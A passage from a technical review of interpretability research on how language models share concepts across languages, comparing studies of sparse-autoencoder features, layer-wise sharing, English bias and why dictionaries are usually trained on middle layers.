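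The antonym features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are active just before the model produces an opposite. In the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues studied, the token at that position is an opening quotation mark, so counting the tokens that activate these features would make them look like punctuation features. But the contexts in which they activate all set up the same task, which is to produce an opposite.

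This example also shows that a feature can be active without having much influence on the output, so establishing that it matters takes an intervention. Of the 27 features that Lindsey and colleagues grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts. Only 10 of those appeared in all three pruned graphs, which keep the features with the most influence on the output. The other 10 had too little influence in at least one language to stay in that language's graph.

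Even a successful intervention doesn't show what a feature represents. Lin and colleagues examined a set of 25 features that, when amplified, helped a model refuse disguised harmful requests. Of these, 21 fired almost exclusively on the first token of the undisguised prompt, which suggests that they weren't responding to harmful content. Amplifying those 21 raised the rate of successful defence from 51% to 91%, while amplifying the other four had no benefit.

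Templeton and colleagues report features that fire both on code with a vulnerability and on prose about vulnerabilities. The two kinds of text share little vocabulary, so such a feature is abstract if it responds to the idea of a security flaw in both, and polysemantic if the code and the prose activate it for separate reasons. Language entropy can't distinguish these cases, because both kinds of passage could be in English. Finding a description that fits both isn't enough either, because a vague enough description fits almost any two things.

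To decide, researchers can change one property at a time, as Templeton and colleagues did with a feature for errors in code. It fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose, so it was not a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero, which involves no misspelling. For the security feature, the equivalent test would use a repaired version of the same code and a passage about software that never mentions a flaw. If the feature did not fire on either, the single meaning would be much more credible. It is harder to check whether the feature fires on *every* kind of security flaw. Templeton and colleagues note that it is difficult to generate an unbiased range of texts about a concept, and that a feature may represent something narrower than its description, a problem that gets worse the more abstract the feature is.

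## Where in the network shared features are found

Most researchers who have compared these measures across layers find the most sharing near the middle of the network. Some find it nearer the start, and others find that the language of a text stays easy to recognise at every depth. They disagree partly because their studies count different things.

### The three-stage picture

The usual explanation for a peak in the middle divides the network into three stages. Early layers combine tokens into words and phrases, middle layers process their meaning, and late layers turn the result back into tokens. The idea goes back to Anthropic's 2022 work on softmax linear units, an activation function designed to make neurons easier to interpret. In models with this function, some early neurons responded to words or phrases spread over several tokens, and some late neurons seemed to do the reverse, helping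 to produce the pieces of a word in order. The researchers called these two processes detokenization and retokenization.

The French antonym prompt that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows why a model might need these stages. The tokenizer splits "contraire" (opposite) into several tokens, which the model has to combine before a general feature for opposites can respond. At the output end, the model needs more than a feature for largeness, because it has to produce a French word for "large" rather than an English or Chinese one.

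Many tokens belong to one language or a few related ones. If the three-stage picture is right, features near the input and output should therefore be mostly language-specific, and shared features should be most common in the middle layers. This is still a hypothesis, based on examining individual neurons, and it doesn't specify how many layers each stage spans or whether every model has all three.

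### Evidence for a peak in the middle

Lindsey and colleagues tested the prediction in March 2025 by measuring, at each layer, how much the features active on a paragraph overlapped with those active on its translations. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features at the beginning and end of the network were highly language-specific, while those in the middle were shared much more across languages.

A smaller model showed less sharing on the same measurement, and the difference was especially large for English with Chinese and French with Chinese. These pairs are more informative than English with French, which have an alphabet and many word pieces in common, so part of their overlap could come from spelling. With only two models, though, we cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences in training.

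Harrasse and colleagues trained their own models to control the mix of languages. They trained four of these, each with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, depending on the model, and the other languages shared the rest equally. All four models used the same tokenizer, trained on equal amounts of each language, so differences between them should reflect the text mixture rather than how words were split into tokens. For each model, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on balanced text and averaged the language entropy of the features in each layer, weighting each feature by how often it fires.

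In all four mixtures, the weighted entropy is low in the first layers, rises sharply towards the middle and falls again towards the output. In another model, trained without English, it follows the same curve and peaks in layers 5 and 6 of 12.

Harrasse and colleagues' Arabic results give some direct evidence for the assembling stage. Even with the balanced tokenizer, an Arabic word takes 1.97 tokens on average, compared with 1.53 for an English word, and 89% of the Arabic pieces have no meaning of their own, compared with 58% of the English ones. In the circuits they traced, the layers up to layer 3 mainly put split words back together. Where the tokenizer had left words whole, features in layer 0 sometimes already connected a word with its translations. The early layers may therefore be language-specific largely because of the tokenizer. Sharing in the middle layers is also incomplete,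 since the circuits for predicting a preposition, as after "It was a piece", stayed language-specific.

The rise and fall does not appear in their 4-layer models, where all layers have similar entropy. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum size to develop it. But the 4-layer models differ from the larger ones in training data as well as size and depth. They learned from translations of TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, instead of web text.

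Individual neurons show a similar peak. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) took 200 word senses, such as "earthquake", and collected Wikipedia sentences with and without each one. They machine-translated the sentences and ran them through BLOOM-560M, an open multilingual model with 24 layers. They ranked the feed-forward neurons by how well their activations separated the two kinds of sentence, and kept the best 500 for each concept in each language. Any two languages share about a sixth of these, or roughly 83 neurons. Two random sets of 500 would share only a few, since the model has around 100,000 feed-forward neurons.

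Riemenschneider and Frank found that the first layers contain many of the best concept neurons, but mostly different ones for different languages. They attribute this to word pieces that the sentences about a concept have in common. For example, a neuron that fires on the token "house" detects houses very well in English text but is useless in Chinese. Substantial overlap between languages appears only in layers 10 to 17 and drops again in the final layers. This overlap also develops late in training, since early on the model's concept neurons are concentrated in the first layer. The larger BLOOM-7B1 shows the same trends.

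Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, compared whole activation vectors instead of features or neurons. They used parallel sentences in English, Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean and models with 32 layers, including Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B. For each sentence, they found the five sentences in the same language with the closest vectors, then counted how many of those five were also among the closest to its translation in the other language. A high overlap means that the two languages arrange their sentences similarly at that depth. The overlap with English peaked in the middle layers. In plots of the vectors, however, Japanese and Korean stayed partly separate from English even in those layers, while Dutch and Italian were close to English at every depth.

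### Results that do not fit

Andrylie and colleagues used SAE-LAPE to find 540 language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. Most of these features are in the middle to late layers, as are most features shared by two to eight of the 15 languages studied. Features shared by nine to 15 languages are concentrated in the early to middle layers.

Andrylie and colleagues read this as support for the three stages, with early layers converting each language into a common form. The result fits the last stage well. But if the early layers are still assembling words of particular languages, it is odd that the most widely shared features are found there, and the middle layers should have few language-specific features.

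*Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, disagrees more openly with this account. It used SAEs to compare early, middle and late layers of the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B in the same five languages as Harrasse and colleagues. Shared features dominated the early layers, and the middle layers had both shared and language-specific features.

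In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) conclude that these features are found throughout the network. They ran 400,000 sentences from European Parliament proceedings, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, through Llama 3.2 1B. For every layer, they averaged each sentence's token vectors, then averaged the results over all sentences in a language to get a centre for that language. In layers 1, 8 and 16, between 98% and 99% of sentences were closest to the centre of their own language. The language clusters overlapped slightly more in layer 8 than in layer 16, but were clearly separate in both. TED talks gave the same result.

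### Why the results differ

The choice of model can't fully explain the differences in results, because three of these studies used Llama 3.2 1B. Harrasse and colleagues checked their result on that model and again found a rise and fall, apart from a jump in the final layer that they attribute to weakly active features.

| Study | What it examines | How it measures sharing | Where sharing is greatest |
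|---|---|---|---|
| Harrasse and colleagues | features of a cross-layer transcoder | average language entropy | middle layers |
| Andrylie and colleagues | frequent SAE features of the feed-forward outputs | number of features shared by 9 to 15 languages | early to middle layers |
| Martins and Dunn | whole vectors, averaged over a sentence | distance to the centre of each language | slightly greater in the middle, low everywhere |

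SAE-LAPE keeps only features that fire on more than 10% of tokens in at least one language, and this filter probably explains much of its result for the early layers. In the 12-layer models of Harrasse and colleagues, the earliest features respond mostly to single tokens, and hardly any word makes up a tenth of a text. If Llama is similar, the filter removes most of the language-specific features in its early layers. The remaining features are more likely to respond to things like punctuation, which many languages share.

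*LangFIR* (2026) selects language-specific features by another method and finds a different distribution. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the earliest and latest layers have the most such features, and the layers in between have a moderate number. This is roughly the pattern the filter would hide, but the comparison isn't a clean test of the filter because the models differ.

Counting features can also give a different answer from weighting them by how active they are. *LangFIR* reports that language-specific features in late layers activate much more strongly than those in early ones. They can also be very frequent: Harrasse and colleagues found a small number that fire on 50 to 100% of the tokens of their language. Suppose a late layer has 990 shared features with an entropy of 0.9, each active on 0.1% of tokens, and 10 language-specific features with an entropy of 0, each active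 on 10% of tokens. The plain average entropy is

$$\frac{990\times 0.9 + 10\times 0}{1000} = 0.89$$

but weighting each feature by its frequency gives

$$\frac{990\times 0.001\times 0.9 + 10\times 0.1\times 0}{990\times 0.001 + 10\times 0.1} = 0.45$$

The plain average counts every feature in the dictionary equally, while the weighted average reflects the features that are typically active when the model reads a token. This layer would count as shared by the plain average but mixed by the weighted one.

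Features in early layers can also look shared across languages for reasons unrelated to meaning. Names, numerals and punctuation often produce the same tokens in several languages, as do word endings such as "-tion" in English and French. A small dictionary of features adds to the problem. The transcoders of Harrasse and colleagues have 24,576 features per layer, too few to give each of their tokenizer's 119,547 tokens its own. This may be why some early features seem to respond to unrelated tokens from different languages.

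The languages used to train the SAEs may matter too. Andrylie and colleagues note that Gemma Scope, the public set of SAEs they used for Gemma 2, was trained mainly on English text. These SAEs probably have few features for particular Arabic or Chinese words, so they have to reconstruct them from the closest features available, perhaps ones for foreign text in general. The same features could then fire on both languages and look shared. If the Gemma 2 2B study also used Gemma Scope, this could explain part of its result. It can't explain the Llama result, because Andrylie and colleagues used SAEs trained on multilingual text there. A direct test would be to train one SAE on English text and another on text balanced across languages, using the same layers of the same model.

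Studies also differ in which part of a layer they analyse. An SAE on the residual stream takes in everything that earlier layers have written and later ones haven't erased. Andrylie and colleagues used SAEs that take in only the output of one feed-forward block. If layer 4 writes a shared signal that stays in the residual stream until layer 12, their method can detect it at layer 4 but may miss it afterwards. This would move the apparent peak towards the input. It is at most a partial explanation, since the cross-layer transcoders also focus on what each feed-forward block contributes and still show a peak in the middle.

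Martins and Dunn used no dictionary, so none of this applies to their result, which is still compatible with extensive sharing. Suppose each sentence's vector is the sum of a part for its meaning, which is the same in every language, and a fixed part for its language. The fixed part shifts all Spanish sentences in one direction and all Portuguese sentences in another, so each language has its own cluster. Even a small shift can be enough to identify the language almost every time, because the variation in meaning is spread over many directions and little of it falls along the line between the centres of two clusters.

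The shift doesn't change which Spanish sentences are close to one another, so Tezuka and Inoue's neighbour measure would show perfect agreement between the languages. An SAE could describe these vectors with shared features plus one feature per language that is active on every sentence in that language. Being able to identify the language from a layer's activations therefore doesn't show that most of the layer's features are language-specific.

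In real models, the language signal may weaken in the middle layers. Riemenschneider and Frank trained a classifier to identify the language from the vector of a single random token in BLOOM-560M. In the fully trained model, its accuracy was 57% in the first layer, rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14 and then recovered. Martins and Dunn averaged over whole sentences, which makes the language easier to recognise and could hide such a dip.

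### Larger models and newer tests

Karne studied Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model much larger than those used in most of these studies. Feature overlap between English sentences and their Russian paraphrases averages 0.39. It drops in the first layer or two, rises to a peak of 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declines. The overlap probably starts high because Karne compared only the last token, which is the same full stop in most sentences. Karne reports the same qualitative pattern in Gemma 3 1B and 12B and in Llama 3.1 8B.

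However, whether the overlap is low in the early layers depends on which languages are compared. For Serbian and Russian, both written in Cyrillic, the overlap is high in the early layers and declines in the second half of the network. Researchers who compared only closely related languages could therefore miss the rise and conclude that the early layers are the most shared.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) finds the same peak for a single topic. It ranks the features most associated with toxic text in each language and compares the lists. In Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, the lists overlap most in the middle layers, though related languages still share more features than distant ones. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) compares models trained on Finnish and English with different amounts of translated text. In all of them, sharing arises in the same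 middle layers, which have few language-specific neurons, so the models don't seem to need translations to develop shared representations. Using interventions on Gemma 3 4B, Qian and Scherrer (2026) similarly find in *Language Defaults Before Content* that content becomes transferable at layer 17 of 34, before the output language is settled at layer 24.

Results for mathematical reasoning are less regular. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* compares five models as they solve the same school problems in six languages. The sparse autoencoder keeps 128 features active at each token position, and the study measures what share of these are also active when the same problem is given in another language.

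| Model | Layers tested | Active features shared |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15–30 of 34 | 87–96% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 16–26 of 28 | rises with depth, from 11–15% to 50–62% in both Qwen3 models |
| Qwen3 4B | 21–34 of 36 | as above |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–20 of 32 | 1–17% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11–27 of 28 | 4–6% |

The Qwen3 models show no sign of a language-specific last stage here. This may be because much of the text near the end of a solution consists of numbers and symbols that are the same in all six languages, so the choice of language matters less in the late layers. The tests also covered only the layers where another measure of similarity between languages was highest, and that measure peaked in the last eighth or so of the layers in every model except Phi-3-mini. The Gemma figure is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't subtract the features that two unrelated problems would share.

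Model families show similar differences on ordinary text. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, grouped tokens with similar vectors into clusters and checked whether English sentences and their Mandarin translations activated the same clusters. Sharing was strongest in Qwen3, weaker in Llama 3.1 8B and absent in GPT-2, which they included as an English-only contrast. They conclude that sharing depends on training. This fits the three stages reasonably well, because a model that has learned only one language has nothing to share between languages in its middle layers.

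Another result from Specht and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the idea that middle layers mainly represent meaning. They used a language model to label each English cluster as grammatical, semantic or both. Purely grammatical clusters remained common through the first half of the layers in Llama 3.1 8B and the first two thirds in Qwen3 8B, and clusters that combined grammar and meaning became more common only after that. The evidence is limited because the clusters are not SAE features and a single model assigned the labels. Still, languages can share a feature for plural nouns as easily as one for bridges, so a peak in shared features may partly reflect shared grammar.

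## Whether the shared concepts are used, and whether they are English

A feature can be active in several languages without affecting what the model writes, because SAEs find patterns in a model's activations whether or not any later layer responds to them.

Researchers test whether a feature has an effect by changing it while the model runs on the same input. If removing the feature changes the output, the model was relying on it. If inserting a feature from an English prompt changes a French answer in the matching way, the model can use a signal from English when it answers in French. This is much better evidence of a shared concept than the feature being active in both languages.

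### Changing one part of the computation

Lindsey and colleagues traced the antonym prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku with their cross-layer transcoder, then intervened on the features they found. They divided the computation into an operation (finding an opposite), an operand ("small") and an output language, and swapped the features for one part at a time.

| Part changed | Where | Features removed | Features added | Answer |
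|---|---|---|---|---|
| operation | middle layers, last token | antonym | synonym, from an English prompt | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| operand | early features on the word for "small" | size | heat, from an English prompt | the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| output language | first few layers, last token | the prompt's language | another language | the same meaning in the other language |

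The first two swaps are the best evidence for shared concepts, because features from an English prompt produced the right French and Chinese words. The three computations still differ in their details, since only 10 of the 27 multilingual features had much influence in all three languages.

The operation swap also required unusually strong activations. Lindsey and colleagues set the synonym features to six times their activation in the original synonym prompt, and the swap began to work at about four times, in all three languages. Ordinary text probably never produces activations that strong in this context, so the experiment shows that these features can set the operation, but not how much they do so at their normal strength.

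The transcoder may capture only part of the antonym signal. The rest would keep pushing the model towards an opposite, and the synonym features would have to outweigh it. The antonym features also help produce "large" by changing which earlier tokens the model attends to, and the graph can't trace this effect.

The model gave a suitable synonym in each language, which suggests that the strong push did not simply disrupt it, since disruption tends to produce nonsense or repetition. The similar threshold across languages also suggests a common mechanism. The main weakness is that the experiment covers only one adjective, and Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

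### Copying activations between prompts

Activation patching avoids the problem of unnatural strength because it uses vectors that the model produced itself. Researchers run a model on two prompts and copy an activation vector from one run into the other. The method doesn't need a dictionary of features. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) applies it to Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers.

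One of their prompts asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the other for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the vector at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. When they copied it at layers 0 to 11, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. At layers 12 to 16 it answered "limone", the Italian for lemon, and at later layers "libro", the Italian for book. The output language therefore reaches the last token at an earlier layer than the concept does.

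This doesn't show that the concept is independent of language, since the model could hold a specifically German idea of a book and translate that into Italian. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged a concept's vectors over several languages and inserted the average at the word to be translated. If each language had its own version of the concept, they argue, the average should be a mixture that the model can't use. Instead, the model translated better with the average. They found the same in six other models, including Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. They also showed that a model could write a definition from an averaged vector.

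A shared concept is the more likely explanation for the averaging result, but the test doesn't rule out separate directions for each language. If each language had its own direction for "book", the average would still contain all of them at reduced strength, and the model might use just one. It would be surprising, though, if a weakened copy worked better than the original.

### Shared features for grammar

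Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, studied grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense in many more languages, 23 in total. They trained SAEs on layer 16 of the 32 layers in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. For each property and language, they also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the layer's activations. They then kept the 32 SAE features with the largest estimated influence on each probe.

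Up to half of these features overlapped between languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. Brinkmann and colleagues then removed every feature that was in the top 32 for at least two languages, and the probes' average performance in Llama 3 fell to 61%, close to chance. Some of those features might be shared only by two related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese. But removing only the most widely shared quarter of the shared features lowered performance almost as much, to 64%.

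However, a probe is not part of the model. The result shows that the probes depended on the shared features. This is unsurprising, since Brinkmann and colleagues had selected those features for their influence on the probes. They also observed that some features with a large effect on a probe had less effect on the text the model generated.

Their translation experiment tests the model more directly. While Llama 3 8B translated between English, French, German and Turkish, they changed a single shared feature for each grammatical property, for example to turn the present tense into the past. This often changed the translation as intended, though not for every property, and it rarely affected the other grammatical properties they checked.

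The strength of the intervention is a problem here too. Brinkmann and colleagues set each feature to a multiple of its highest observed activation, choosing the multiple that worked best. On more natural sentences, they had to tune the strength separately for each property and language, and some interventions failed or produced nonsense. The experiment shows that one feature can serve the same grammatical function in several languages, but the success rates come from tuned interventions.

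They also trained the SAEs on mostly English text, which could make features look more widely shared than they are. When they replaced Llama 3's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model kept about 93% of its predictive performance on English and French but 81% on Chinese. The translation results are less vulnerable to this problem, because a feature that merely looked shared would be unlikely to produce the right grammatical change in each language.

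### The logit lens and the case for English

Even if a model uses shared concepts, they might resemble English more than other languages. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, started much of this debate with the Llama 2 models, whose training text was about 90% English. They used the logit lens, which treats a vector from an intermediate layer as if it were the final one and turns it into probabilities for the next token. With $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ for the vector after layer $\ell$, rescaled as the model does before its output step, and $\mathbf{u}_t$ for the model's learned output vector for token $t$,

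$$P_\ell(t) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{u}_t\cdot\mathbf{h}_\ell}}{\sum_s e^{\mathbf{u}_s\cdot\mathbf{h}_\ell}}$$

One prompt asked for the Chinese translation of the French word "fleur". The final layer gave the correct answer, "花", but the logit lens showed the English word "flower" in the layers before it.

This was typical. In the 80-layer Llama 2 70B, the lens gave almost random tokens for the first 40 layers. English translations of the answer dominated in layers 41 to 70, and the Chinese word dominated in the last ten. This sequence doesn't necessarily mean that the model translates French into English and then English into Chinese.

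Wendler and colleagues rejected that conclusion because the logit lens measures only how well the vector lines up with the output vectors of tokens. On a scale where a typical token's own output vector scores 100%, the vectors in Llama 2 70B scored only about 20% until layer 70, after which the score rose to 30%. The lens therefore does not capture most of the information in the middle layers. The researchers proposed that the model works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages.

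The formula also exaggerates small differences. Suppose a vector for the concept of a flower scores 12 with "flower", 9 with "花", and far lower with every other token. The exponential turns the difference of 3 into a ratio of about 20 to 1, so the lens assigns about 95% to English and 5% to Chinese, even though the vector is close to both words.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that English plays a stronger role. They had four open models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the intermediate layers. When the models wrote in Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, the model trained on the most languages.

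The effect was strongest for nouns and verbs. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared first in English, but grammatical words such as "du" and "le" did not. Schut and colleagues conclude that models choose the important words in a space closest to English and then translate them.

They also computed a direction for a topic, such as animals, from sentences in one language and added it to the model's activations to make the model write about that topic. Directions computed from English generally worked best, even when the output was in another language. They argue that the source language shouldn't matter in a universal space.

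That argument assumes that the directions are equally accurate estimates of the same concept. The models learned from far more English text, so English sentences may give a cleaner estimate of a shared direction. In another experiment that fits this reading, they mixed the activations for the same fact, the capital of a country, from prompts in two languages. The models mostly kept giving the right capital, while the mixture changed the language of the answer. This suggests that the models represent the fact and the language at least partly separately, though they tended to answer in English.

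The amount of English that researchers find also depends on their method. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same intermediate activations, using questions in ten languages other than English. The first was the logit lens, and the second was the tuned lens, which converts each vector into a prediction of the final layer's vector before decoding it. For the third, they fitted a cluster to each language's activations and calculated which cluster a new activation probably belonged to.

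The logit lens found the most English, while the other two methods pointed more towards the languages in the task. The difference between the logit lens and the clusters was especially large for Llama 3.1. For Apertus, one of the most multilingual models tested, both the logit lens and the clusters showed little English.

Both alternatives have their own biases. The clusters come from text in each language, so the method may mainly detect the language of the prompt. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it learns to predict the final output, and so could remove the English stage they were looking for. Bayazit and colleagues have no independent measure of a model's "internal language" to show which method is right. Schut and colleagues' percentages are therefore useful for comparing models under one method, but they don't measure what share of the computation happens in English.

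### English as the default output

Lindsey and colleagues suggest how shared concepts could still favour English. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the multilingual features for saying "large" tend to have stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their translations. Words in other languages depend more on language-specific features. Some features hold back the English word and promote words in other languages, and the English quotation-mark features work partly by suppressing them. English is the default output, and answering in French or Chinese requires an extra signal.

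Shared features can form without English, though. Harrasse and colleagues trained a model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, and feature sharing still peaked in layers 5 and 6 of 12. But this model can't show whether shared concepts lean towards English in models trained mostly on English text.

In their models that did learn English, Harrasse and colleagues also tried to switch the output language. They set the late-layer features for one language to zero and added those for another, using activations from a translated prompt. The correct word in the new language moved up the ranking of likely next tokens, but making it the top prediction usually required changing more features or searching for a better intervention strength. These features influence the output language but don't seem to control it alone.

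Lindsey and colleagues instead switched the language with features in the first few layers. The two results are consistent, because Harrasse and colleagues find that the late language features draw on features in early layers and on the input tokens. The two groups may have intervened at opposite ends of the same pathway.

Qian and Scherrer separate English from content more clearly. They took passages that the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the last-token vector from the good run into the bad one. When the good run was a translation into English, copying at layer 15 or 16 switched many outputs to English. A vector from an unrelated passage worked just as well, so the copying transferred a signal for English but no information about the passage.

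Content became transferable one layer later. In a separate test with four-choice reading questions, copying the vector from a language in which the model had answered correctly gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. With vectors from other questions, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. The two steps occurred in the same order in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, though at different depths, and were less distinct in Llama.

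The early signal that Qian and Scherrer call an English default came from prompts that asked for English, so the experiment mainly shows that English is easy to select early. It is weaker evidence that the model starts from English when a prompt asks for another language.

They also tried to reproduce the switch with SAE features for the relevant languages. Copying whole vectors had put 76–97% of the outputs into English, but changing the features left the share at 0–5%, even at four times the standard strength. They had chosen only three to seven features per layer, so other features might have worked. For closely related languages such as Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk, a few dozen SAE features captured the difference well, but changing either those features or the whole vector at the last token had little effect on the output language.

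### Which claims conflict

Most of these results are compatible. The findings of Wendler, Lindsey and Harrasse and their colleagues all fit an account in which a model computes with shared concepts that are closer to English words than to words in other languages, and produces English unless a language signal makes it use another language. The result from the model trained without English contradicts only the claim that shared concepts exist because of English.

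The disagreement is over whether the model chooses meanings in English before translating them. Schut and colleagues argue that it does for nouns and verbs, and that the shared space is therefore not universal. The dispute is partly about the word "universal". A space that favours English isn't universal if the word means that every language must work equally well, but it can be if the word means that languages use the same features. The swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the averaged concepts in Llama 2 7B support this weaker sense, and Schut and colleagues' data don't rule it out.

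It is also unclear whether the output language or the concept appears first in the model's layers. Dumas and colleagues found that the output language, Italian, appeared before the concept. Qian and Scherrer found that English as an output language appeared before the content, but that most other output languages appeared after it. The two studies used different tasks, with single words translated in one and whole sentences in the other. Dumas and colleagues also mention work on factual recall in which the concept appeared before the language, so there may be no fixed order.

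A more direct test of the English hypothesis would be to remove English-specific signals from the middle layers while a model translates from French to Chinese. The translation should fail if the model first selects an English word, but should mostly still work if the model uses shared concepts that are merely close to English.

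## Why sparse autoencoders are often trained on middle layers

Some of the evidence for shared concepts comes from studies that each examined a single layer. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their SAEs on layer 16 of 32, and Templeton and colleagues trained theirs on a layer halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers who examine only a middle layer can find abstract features there, but they can't tell whether other layers have just as many. How much this weakens the evidence depends on why they chose the middle and what the other layers contain.

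### The choice for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues gave three reasons for their choice. One was that an SAE takes less compute to train and run on the residual stream than on a feed-forward block's neurons, because the residual stream has fewer numbers per token. In GPT-2 XL, for example, the residual stream has 1,600 numbers per token and each feed-forward block has 6,400 neurons, so an SAE on the residual stream needs a quarter as many weights as one with the same number of features on the neurons.

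They also hoped to reduce what they call cross-layer superposition. Several feed-forward blocks may each contribute part of a feature, and an SAE trained on just one block would find only a fragment. The residual stream adds the contributions together, so an SAE at layer 20 could capture a feature that layers 17 to 20 built jointly, though it would miss whatever later layers add.

Both of these are reasons to use the residual stream, but neither favours the middle. Cross-layer superposition is, if anything, an argument for a later layer, where the sum is more complete. The only reason specific to the middle was that Templeton and colleagues expected, before training, to find "interesting, abstract features" there, based on earlier research. They didn't compare other layers, so their results can show that the middle contains abstract features, but not that it contains more of them than other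 layers.

Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million features, of which about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million were live. Some of these were very abstract. One feature for addition in computer code fired on a function's name if the function added its inputs, but not if it multiplied them. It also fired on a function that only called another function to do the addition. When they set the feature to five times its maximum activation, the model answered that a function multiplying 1 by 2 would return 3. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responds to the bridge in many languages, also fired on pictures of it, even though the SAE's training data contained only text.

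These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such features are. Templeton and colleagues think they are quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, even in this one layer.

### Similar reasons, different layers

The following month, OpenAI published a similar project that used a much later layer. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4. They wanted a layer near the end that would contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. For GPT-2 small, they used layer 8 of 12.

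Unlike Templeton and colleagues, Gao and colleagues compared layers, though only in GPT-2 small. Short token patterns, such as a phrase with one word left open, explained features better in earlier layers. Single features from later layers were better at predicting the answers to 61 yes-or-no tasks, including classifying sentiment. In early experiments, the last layer gave worse results than layer 8. However, replacing activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions harmed the model's predictions more in later layers.

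*Inside Tiny Aya*, a 2026 project from Cohere Labs' open-science community, used layer 28 of 36 in a small model built for more than 70 languages. The researchers reasoned that features at this depth no longer represent the identity of individual tokens, while the model's prediction of the next token is not yet fixed. They classed about 76% of the dictionary's 16,384 features as universal, meaning they fire broadly across writing systems.

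This figure may be too high. The researchers trained the SAE to keep an average of 64 features active per token, but the released version activates about 140, and some of the extra, weakly active features may count as universal only because they respond slightly to all kinds of text. Without another layer for comparison, we also can't tell whether sharing is unusually high at layer 28.

All three groups wanted a layer that represented more than individual tokens but was not yet specialized for producing the output. This rules out both ends of the network but leaves a wide range in between, and the groups chose layers about 50%, 83% and 78% of the way through their models. *SAEPO* (2026) used SAEs to guide further training of language models and placed the SAEs three quarters of the way through two Qwen3 models, at layer 21 of 28 and layer 27 of 36.

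### The selection effect

The compute and storage needed to train SAEs on every layer help explain why so many studies used one layer. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) note in *Gemma Scope* that SAE research on modern models had normally used the residual stream at a single layer. Their release covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and they stored about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 million gigabytes) of activations.

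If most dictionaries are trained on middle layers, most reported abstract features will come from those layers, even if such features are equally common at every depth. Gemma Scope reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because it provides many more dictionary sizes for some layers than for others. The table shows the residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers numbered 0 to 25. The totals count each size once, though the release includes several versions with different levels of sparsity.

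| Layer | Number of dictionary sizes | Total features per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 | about 2.1 million |
| 5 and 19 | 3 | about 1.1 million |
| each of the other 23 | 2 | about 82,000 |

By this count, layer 12 has a third of all the residual-stream features in the suite. Even if abstract features made up the same share of every dictionary, a third of those found by random browsing would be in this layer. Many of these would be repeats, since dictionaries of different sizes often contain similar features.

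Differences in dictionary size also bias comparisons between layers. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries to get their own features. Comparing the million-feature dictionary at layer 12 with a 65,000-feature one at layer 8 could therefore make the middle layer look richer in specific concepts just because its dictionary is larger.

This imbalance carries over into later studies, where the middle can remain the standard choice simply because the best tools and most of the earlier results are there. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) focused on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of the 42 in Gemma 2 9B when it examined how dictionary size and sparsity affect reconstruction errors, because these layers had the most SAEs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) still used layer 12 for its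 Gemma experiments.

### What suites covering every layer show

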